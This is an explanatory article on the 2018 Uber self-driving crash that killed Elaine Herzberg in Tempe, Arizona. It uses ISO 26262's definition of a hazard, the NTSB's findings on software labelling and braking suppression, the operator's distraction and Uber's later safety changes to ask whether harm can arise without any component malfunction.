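# Automated Driving Crashes Without Component Faults and the Definition of a Hazard

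## What does it mean to define a hazard by malfunction?

Automated cars have killed and injured people in crashes where every part worked as built. In the clearest case, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's systems reported no failure. Carmakers at the time managed the safety of vehicle electronics with ISO 26262, first published in 2011 as *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Read literally, this definition implies that either something in the car malfunctioned after all or the car killed Herzberg without presenting a hazard.

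ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published that edition in November 2011 and withdrew it in December 2018, when a second edition replaced it. Compliance is voluntary, and the standard's legal weight is indirect. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that an American manufacturer facing a product-liability claim has a much stronger defence if its safety work matched the industry's best practice. The 2011 edition also covered only series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, so a company could argue that an experimental car fell outside it. But engineers had already applied its vocabulary to automated driving. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), a paper on a driverless vehicle that shields road workers, concludes that the definitions of hazard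 and malfunctioning behaviour also apply to that vehicle.

### The vocabulary

The definitions in the table build on one another. An "item" is the system or function to which an engineer applies the standard, and an "element" is any part of an item.

| Term | Meaning in ISO 26262 | Rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to people's health | – |
| Risk | How probable harm is, combined with how severe it would be | Harm |
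| Unreasonable risk | Risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards | Risk |
| Fault | An abnormal condition that can make an element or item fail | – |
| Error | A gap between a computed or measured value and the correct one | Often a fault |
| Failure | Loss or reduction of the ability to perform a function as required | Often an error |
| Malfunctioning behaviour | "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" | Failure |
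| Hazard | Potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item | Harm, malfunctioning behaviour |
| Functional safety | Absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems cause | Unreasonable risk, hazard |

Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) quote the ISO 26262 definitions of hazard and malfunctioning behaviour from the 2011 edition in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. Koopman and Widen (2024) give the same wording for the 2018 edition in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. The entries for fault, error and failure follow *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from Ansys, which sells safety-analysis software.

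Faults are either random or systematic. A random hardware fault, such as a worn chip, occurs unpredictably, but engineers can estimate its rate. A systematic fault is an error in design or code that produces the same result whenever the same conditions recur. Software has only systematic faults, so adding a second copy helps much less than it does with hardware. Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams writing the same program tended to make the same mistakes.

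The definitions cover more than the word "malfunction" suggests. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guidelines that accompany the second edition, includes faults that stem from "design or specification issues" among systematic faults. According to a note in the Ansys glossary, performing a function as required is a stricter standard than performing it as specified, so a wrong specification can produce a failure. Malfunctioning behaviour also includes "unintended" behaviour, with no mention of a broken part. Which behaviour counts as unintended depends on whether "design intent" means the written specification or the purpose behind it.

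### A brake controller with a bad memory cell

An ordinary brake system shows how the terms connect. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) describes a car whose brake control module calculates the car's speed from wheel sensors and adjusts the hydraulic pressure at each wheel through valves. For antilock braking, the module compares each wheel's speed with the car's. If a wheel turns much more slowly than the car is travelling, the tyre is sliding, and the module releases pressure at that wheel until it grips again.

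Suppose a memory cell in the module wears out, which is a random fault. The stored vehicle speed then reads 100 km/h when the car is doing 50, which is an error. The module compares the wheel speeds with this figure, so four wheels rolling normally at 50 km/h all appear to have 50 per cent slip, and it releases the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal. The braking function has failed, and the car is showing malfunctioning behaviour because it was not designed to release the brakes at that moment. The hazard is the potential for injury from the lost braking.

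A hazard need not cause harm on an empty test track. The standard has a separate term, "hazardous event", for a hazard combined with an operational situation, such as a car approaching an occupied pedestrian crossing. Harm follows if the people involved cannot act in time to avoid it. A programmer who entered the wrong wheel diameter could cause much the same sequence through a systematic fault, which would affect every car of that model.

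Engineers grade each hazardous event to decide how much protection it needs. According to Schildbach, they score severity from 0 to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means that an average driver could hardly avoid the harm. If no score is zero, they add the three. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), ASIL D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Sudden loss of braking in town traffic could plausibly score the full 10. The hardware target for ASIL D is at most 10 dangerous random failures in a billion hours of operation.

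### Nominal performance, and why ISO left it out

All of this concerns a system that departs from its design. ISO expressly excluded "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed, from the scope of the 2011 edition. The exclusion applied even where separate performance standards existed, and ISO gave brake systems and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, as examples. ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the drafters deleted the sentence stating this exclusion from the vocabulary volume in 2018. The deletion changed little because the sentence remains in other volumes, including the safety management volume and the guidelines.

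Adaptive cruise control shows how a definition based on malfunction can miss a hazard. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes a driver who leaves it switched on while exiting a highway on a tight curve. Because the forward radar has a limited view, the system may not slow the car enough, and the car may hit the vehicle ahead even though nothing has broken. A strict reading of the definition would exclude this case, but Van Eikema Hommes applies the grading tables anyway and gets a severity of 3 and an exposure of 2. The tables treat the absence of a driver aid as easy to control, with a score of 0 or 1, so a potentially fatal collision is left to ordinary quality management. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone had the evidence for such a low controllability score, but acknowledges that a worse driving scenario might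 raise the final grade.

The limit had a fairly good practical reason. Engineers can list deviations from a specification, analyse them and test for them. Becker and colleagues did this for the brake system by applying seven prompts to each function: loss of the function, more than intended, less than intended, wrong timing, wrong direction, not requested, and locked. "Less than intended", applied to brake pressure, gives the memory-cell case above. Together with a second method that looks for unsafe commands, this produced nine vehicle-level hazards, and further analysis turned these into 198 safety requirements. Engineers can then test whether a car meets the requirements by injecting simulated faults.

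No comparable list exists for everything a correctly working car might meet on a public road. Schildbach notes that the number of requirements for an automated vehicle explodes and may even become infinite. This hardly mattered for the systems ISO 26262 was written to cover. An airbag has to inflate in a crash that calls for it and otherwise stay folded, and once engineers have specified that job well, most of the remaining danger lies in malfunction. Koopman and Widen identify the underlying assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. This is reasonable for an airbag, but much less so for a machine that has to recognise a person crossing a dark road.

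Warnings about the gap predate the Tempe crash. Van Eikema Hommes, writing for the US vehicle regulator in June 2016, cautioned that a definition tied to design intent may miss dangers that arise when systems interact badly but none of them fails. Bagschik and colleagues encountered the problem with their road-works vehicle. In some of their scenes, the vehicle was working properly but outside the conditions it was designed for, and they accepted that such scenes could end in a mishap without any malfunction. They counted leaving those conditions as a single failure, which kept the cases in the analysis but meant calling something a failure when nothing had failed.

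ISO/IEC Guide 51, ISO's general guide for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard more broadly, as a potential source of harm. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the malfunction clause in ISO 26262 restricts the definition to that standard's own scope. Guide 51 also defines harm more broadly, adding damage to property and the environment to human injury, as quoted in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). ISO later wrote ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

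### Levels of automation and two agencies

How much a car's behaviour contributes to a crash depends on what the car was supposed to be doing. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) leaves the driving to the human and brakes only when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts sustained automation into levels. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human driver must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 system may hand control back to the driver with notice, a Level 4 system needs no driver under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. A human operator may still supervise an ADS in a test vehicle, as in Tempe.

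The shift disrupts the grading scheme described above, because controllability largely measures a driver's ability to avoid harm. Schildbach expects the controllability score to rise to its maximum for most automated vehicles, whose occupants may be unable to drive.

Two US federal agencies deal with such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot regulate, and a company may decline its recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, sets vehicle safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own cars to those standards, and NHTSA can compel a recall when it finds a safety-related defect.

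Neither agency has to find a malfunction in ISO's sense before it acts. Van Eikema Hommes describes the federal concept of motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance", which plainly covers a car that works as designed but performs badly. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA in practice treats a behaviour, design flaw or other issue as a safety defect if it can associate it with a pattern of losses, and some of its cases are hard to trace to any specific technical defect. A crash can therefore lead to a recall even if no one has determined whether the car malfunctioned.

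### A test for counterexamples

ISO limited the malfunction clause to functional safety, so a crash without a malfunction does not refute ISO 26262. A stronger claim is that malfunction is enough to define a hazard for an automated car. A crash is evidence against this claim if the system's own behaviour led to the harm and nobody can identify a departure from its design.

A defender of the definition can dispute either that the system caused the harm or that it did so without departing from its design intent. The defender can dispute the first claim by attributing the harm to something else, most often the human who was supposed to be watching. The defender can dispute the second by looking harder for a departure, perhaps a flaw in the specification that counts as a systematic fault, or by arguing that the design intent was safe driving and the car failed to deliver it. The brake controller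 with the bad memory cell is not a counterexample, because anyone who opens the module can identify the departure. The cruise-control crash on the exit ramp comes closer. The radar did what its designers expected, so the remaining dispute is whether the collision was caused by the system or by the driver who left it switched on.

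## What happened in Tempe on 18 March 2018?

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with an ADS still under development. The car logged each detection, the label its software gave the object and its response, so investigators could follow the last six seconds before the crash in nearly tenth-of-a-second detail. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest account. A supporting technical file, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, gives the same timeline with more heavily rounded speeds.

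At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane, just under the 45 mph limit. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and it had been under computer control for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting. The lone operator was looking down towards a phone, and the NTSB later named this distraction as the probable cause. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle from the central median towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (about 115 m) further north.

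The car had radar, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, about 350 feet (107 m) away |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar registers a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | New label, no history |
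| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Static or along the left lane | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Steering plan no longer possible; system starts to withhold braking |
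| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |

The car's speed falls in the last rows because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg. It had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. The system did plan a slowdown for her 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a communication delay the NTSB could not tell whether it began before the operator took the wheel. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

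Uber supplied most of these data. The NTSB found Uber's record of the car's motion consistent with the data from Volvo's recorders, which supports the reported speeds. Volvo's recorders did not store the labels or predicted paths, so for those the investigators relied on Uber's data and on a playback that Uber provided at their request.

### How the software missed a person crossing

The software tracked the position of each object it detected, gave the object a label, and then predicted where it would go. The prediction drew on the object's earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history, and on a "goal" that depended on the label. An object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal. The software assumed it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's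 path.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting the person and labeling them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

The most damaging rule made the software stop using an object's tracking history whenever it relabelled the object. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's final report, Herzberg moved roughly 9 m to the right between first detection and impact, at a brisk walking pace of about 1.6 m/s. A few seconds of positions would have shown that movement plainly. But the labels kept changing, and after each change the software had only one position to use, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

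The prediction was wrong in a different way when a label persisted. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had labeled Herzberg a bicycle for a tenth of a second, during which she moved perhaps 15 cm. With so little tracking history, it relied mainly on the object's assumed goal and predicted a bicycle riding north in the next lane. This prediction, like the earlier one, did not put her in the car's path.

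At 1.5 seconds before impact, the lidar data placed her partly in the car's lane, and the system again classified her as a static "other". It planned to pass the object on its right, the direction in which she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible. The software still had not identified her as a person crossing the road. It classified her as a bicycle, predicted a path in the car's lane, and registered an emergency because she was already there.

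IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. The NTSB is partly responsible for that reading. One passage of its final report says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The analysis later in the report is more careful, and says the system could identify pedestrians in such places but would not predict that they would cross. A system that cannot identify pedestrians there needs better recognition, whereas one that identifies them but does not predict that they will cross needs a different rule about what pedestrians do. Uber's software needed the new rule in any case, and that night it also failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian.

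### Three braking decisions

Early public accounts of the braking were inaccurate. In May 2018 the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* stated that Volvo's driver-assistance functions were off under computer control. It separately stated that, according to Uber, emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" in that mode, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Fortune (2018) combined these statements and gave erratic behaviour as Uber's reason for disabling Volvo's system. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the car did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. The NTSB's final report describes three design decisions, each with its own effect.

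Volvo sold the XC90 with City Safety, a package that warns the driver of a likely collision and includes AEB. The version in this car could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was active whenever a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's ADS took over, an arrangement Volvo had made possible. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from Volvo's AEB and Uber's ADS. Neither company cited erratic behaviour as a reason.

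**Uber's automated driving system withheld braking for one second after it detected an emergency.** Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³. Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber included the delay because an immature system might detect hazards that did not exist and respond with extreme manoeuvres.

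**Uber's system braked hard only if it calculated that this would avoid a collision, not just to reduce the impact.** If the danger remained after the one-second wait, the system checked whether braking within the two limits would avoid the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, leaving the operator to handle the emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that needed more than the limits allowed, so the system could brake hard only if the situation had eased during the wait, which did not happen in Tempe.

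The preliminary wording was therefore too simple even for Uber's own system, which could brake at up to 7 m/s² in some circumstances. The preliminary report also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, while the final report describes an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Some figures in the preliminary report also differ, with the emergency detected 1.3 seconds before impact and the threshold set at 6.5 m/s².

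Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. In *Reality check* (2018), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, describes a production Tesla Model 3 that slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles under driver assistance. Seven of these slowdowns happened where tree shadows fell across the road. The slowdowns were mild, but the IIHS warned that more forceful braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic. Uber reported 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars under computer control. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking played a part in any of these collisions.

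The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a developmental system. But it objected to Uber combining this delay with removing Volvo's automatic braking without replacing all of its functions, and with ruling out braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The board concluded that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it had replaced.

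### The last 22 metres

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the limits affected the crash. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Averaging the speeds over the following intervals puts it about 22.3 m from the point of impact. The calculation below is an illustration that ignores the delay before real brakes take hold and assumes Herzberg was standing still where the car hit her.

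Tempe police measured the car's average deceleration under hard braking on that stretch of road at 0.92 g, or about 9.0 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 373 ÷ 18.0, or about 20.7 m. Full braking would have stopped the car about 1.6 m short of her. A brake delay of a tenth of a second would have added 1.9 m to the stopping distance, and the car would have hit her at about 5 mph.

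With deceleration capped at 7 m/s², the car cannot stop in time. Braking over 22.3 m reduces the square of its speed by 2 × 7 × 22.3 = 312, from 373 to 61, so it hits her at 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

The jerk limit matters more than the cap. At 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left, or slightly more once it began to slow. In *t* seconds of such braking, the car loses 2.5*t*² m/s. It covers the 22.3 m in about 1.23 seconds, loses 3.8 m/s, and hits her at about 35 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. Including the gentle slowing already under way for the turn would bring the impact speed closer to 30 mph. If the jerk limit were 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted after the crash, and the cap stayed at 7 m/s², the impact speed would be about 23 mph.

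Such differences in impact speed matter a great deal for a pedestrian. The IIHS estimated that an alert driver who reacted only when Herzberg appeared on the dashboard video would have hit her at 30 mph. It thought even that reduction in speed might have raised her chances of survival.

The same figures show that Uber needed to change both the delay and the rule against softening an impact, because each limited the benefit of changing the other. When action suppression ended, the car was about 3.5 m from her. Full braking from there would have cut the impact speed only to about 36 mph, so dropping the rule alone would have gained very little. Dropping the delay alone would have started the alarm and the gradual slowdown a second earlier, but the system still would not have braked hard, because the collision was already unavoidable within its limits.

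When the software first applied the label "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away. Stopping from 44.6 mph within both of Uber's limits takes about 42 m. If the software had correctly predicted the crossing then, the situation would not have met Uber's definition of an emergency, and the system could have stopped the car with ordinary braking.

### Tests of what might have happened

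Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded had it been active. Its engineers knew the car's speed and position, and they varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to produce 20 versions of her path, each a straight line at constant speed. The system recognised at 50 m that she was on a collision course. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

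In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path, so it did not have to stop. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats her as stationary. Slowing early therefore makes any impact less severe and also gives the pedestrian more time to get clear.

Volvo had a stake in this result, and its model assumed ideal sensors, a generous assumption for a dark road and a person in dark clothes pushing a bicycle. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's description of City Safety, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was traveling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began. Within those limits, it should still have been traveling at about 13 mph or more at impact, unless something else also slowed it.

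Physical tests partly resolve the doubt about sensors. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, took an XC90 of the same model year as the Tempe car to a closed course and drove it at the same speed towards a motorised dummy that crossed the road pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it. The IIHS adds that Thatcham ran the test in the dark. The test provides the best evidence on this point because it used real sensors and closely copied the scene, though a dummy on a test track is an easier target than a person on a public road.

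Other tests were run at lower speeds. The IIHS tested an XC90 at 35 mph and found it extremely capable of avoiding a pedestrian. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, and at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph) the car avoided an adult crossing its path. These results support Volvo's case only weakly, because a car at 44 mph has about 40 per cent more kinetic energy than one at 37 mph.

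David Zuby, the IIHS's chief research officer, said that the Volvo system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB wrote only that it might have. The simulation alone fits the NTSB's weaker wording, but together with Thatcham's test it suggests that Volvo's system would probably have made the impact much less severe, and may well have prevented it.

Uber also fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. The new version detected Herzberg and labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before impact and, by Uber's account, avoided the crash. The result shows that the original sensors had gathered enough information for better software to use. It is weak evidence of how the new software would handle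 the next unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software. The improvement also can't be attributed to a particular change, because the September version included changes unrelated to the NTSB's list.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, an internal audit had recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent. By the restart Uber had made these technical changes:

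- Volvo's collision warning and AEB stayed on while Uber's ADS drove. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency to end the interference, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them to predict its path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could now get the goal of crossing the road.
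- Uber removed action suppression, first shortening it to less than a second and watching the effect.
- The system braked hard in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of the impact.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

Uber had planned some of these changes, in various areas, before the crash, but the NTSB's technical file mentions them without details. The two obstacles to running Volvo's AEB alongside the ADS were resolved within nine months.

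Uber also reported that hard braking for false alarms did not increase after it removed action suppression. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car at that speed has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph and can stop in a much shorter distance, so the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake hard. Uber had tested its cars in Tempe at up to 45 mph, and its Pittsburgh result does not show how often the revised system would have braked unnecessarily at that speed.

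## What did investigators and prosecutors say caused the Tempe crash?

On 19 November 2019 the NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB did not list the software's errors as a cause or contributing factor, although Uber rewrote the software that had misjudged Herzberg's path.

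The NTSB looks for the causes of crashes to prevent future ones. It does not assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil damages suits. Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

### What the NTSB ruled out

Investigators inspected the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels and tyres, and found no defect that could have affected its performance. Technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB also ruled out the emergency response, the operator's licence and training, and fatigue or intoxication as factors. The evidence on intoxication is fairly thin, because a police specialist who examined the operator at the scene saw no grounds for a test, and Uber did not follow its own policy of testing operators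 after a crash.

The evidence that nothing broke is stronger for the Volvo than for Uber's driving system. Investigators examined the Volvo's parts directly, but for the driving system the NTSB relied on recorded data and the system's own fault reporting. Fault reporting can reveal a dead sensor, but not a bad rule that the software followed. The formal finding excludes the "mechanical condition of the vehicle" as a factor but does not clear the driving system.

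### The evidence against the operator

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven the route 73 times under computer control. A camera inside the car recorded her face, and the NTSB measured where she looked during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

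Streaming service records show that the operator's account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The camera also filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the console before she set off. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to log events. But the tablet's data show that she entered nothing on it near the time of the crash.

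According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said she was instead looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. In both accounts she was not watching the road, but the phone on the console was outside the camera's view, so the video alone cannot show which screen she was watching. If the lawyers were right, Uber's working practices had more to do with the distraction than the NTSB's reference to a "personal cell phone" suggests.

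To judge whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, the NTSB counted from when the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet (74 m) from the collision point. Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left. The radar had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then still finishing the bend, and drivers in a bend do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The NTSB estimated that a driver who began full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time.

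That estimate is probably too strict. It seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds to impact. But the 3.9 seconds apply to a car that hardly slows, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Calculating from distance gives a better estimate. At 44.8 mph (20.0 m/s) and the 0.92 g that police measured, the car needed about 22 m to stop. That left 52 m, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice Herzberg and press the brake. Uber's rules required operators to keep a foot hovering over the pedal.

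The conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe looks sound, even though the dashboard video shows Herzberg only about 2 seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer of similar height and in similar dark clothes stood along her likely path with a bicycle. A second officer, driving the crash car towards the spot at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet (194 m). The test was easy because the driver was going slowly and knew that someone was there, but an attentive operator needed to see Herzberg from only 74 m. NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour also found visibility considerably better than in the video.

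### Why Uber should have expected her to look away

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its human supervisor less reliable. The agency found the same problem in studies of air traffic control and in the grounding of a passenger ship. It called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency.

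Streaming a television show at work is more than a lapse of attention, however, and the NTSB also described the operator's 26.5-second glance as deliberate. An employer should respond to deliberate rule-breaking with discipline and to complacency by redesigning the job. The NTSB did not say how much each contributed to her behaviour. This may not matter much for Uber's responsibility, because the company could have expected both and had cameras that would have shown either.

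Uber knew before the crash that some operators used phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed some of the interior video and identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. Its policy prescribed dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors told the NTSB they rarely looked at the recordings, and Uber said checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

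Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one ready to take over and one who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, and used the change to put more cars on the road. Vasquez, who had started training for the passenger-seat job, switched to driving alone on 25 October. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking simpler, but the lone operator now had to look away from the road to use it and no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch.

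Uber's arrangement depended on an operator who was already watching the road, and an alarm could not easily have made up for inattention. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control 3 seconds later. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alarm at that moment would have come too late for another 3-second response.

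The company had little in place to catch such weaknesses. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. The NTSB also found that Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically, and Vasquez had never taken a drug test, even before Uber hired her. Drugs played no known part in her driving, so the missing tests are evidence of how Uber operated more than of what caused the crash.

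After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and set up a separate safety department. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Limitations and missing layers

The NTSB called the software's weaknesses "functional limitations" and found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk they posed. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians away from crosswalks, so the company had good reason to anticipate them. Uber also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the operators to deal with jaywalkers, but its software had no rule to predict jaywalking.

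The argument starts from the premise that a driving system under development will make mistakes, including missed objects and false alarms, and that its developer cannot remove them all before testing on public roads. The danger of a mistake therefore depends on what else might prevent a collision, and the NTSB examined each of those protections. Uber's decisions about braking had weakened the car's own protection, and a lone operator whom Uber rarely checked was a poor substitute.

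This argument does not depend on the software having departed from its design. The NTSB used "failures" for any case in which the system performed badly, so its reference to expected "failures" is not evidence of a failure as ISO 26262 defines the term. The same test would apply to a broken part, and Uber had provided protection for that case, since a sensor error or system fault could make the driving system disengage and sound an alarm. A wrong label set off no alarm because the software could not detect that the label was wrong.

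One weakness of judging a test programme by its layers of protection is that the NTSB did not specify how many layers are enough or how good each must be. It acknowledged that a standard measure of how well a driving system perceives its surroundings would be difficult to develop, and instead asked for a broad review of each developer's safety plan.

Its recommendations follow that approach, and none of the six asks for a change to the software. The NTSB (2019) sent them in letters dated 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days:

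- Uber should finish building a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work.
- NHTSA should require safety self-assessment reports from anyone testing a driving system on public roads, and should evaluate them continuously. (This made two recommendations.)
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the developer will manage crash risk and inattentive operators, and should have experts review it before granting a permit. (This also made two.)
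- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, should encourage other states to do the same.

NHTSA's existing reports were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona required no application if a person sat in the car. It suspended Uber's testing after the crash but did not change its rules, and as of November 2019 another company could have tested there the same way Uber had.

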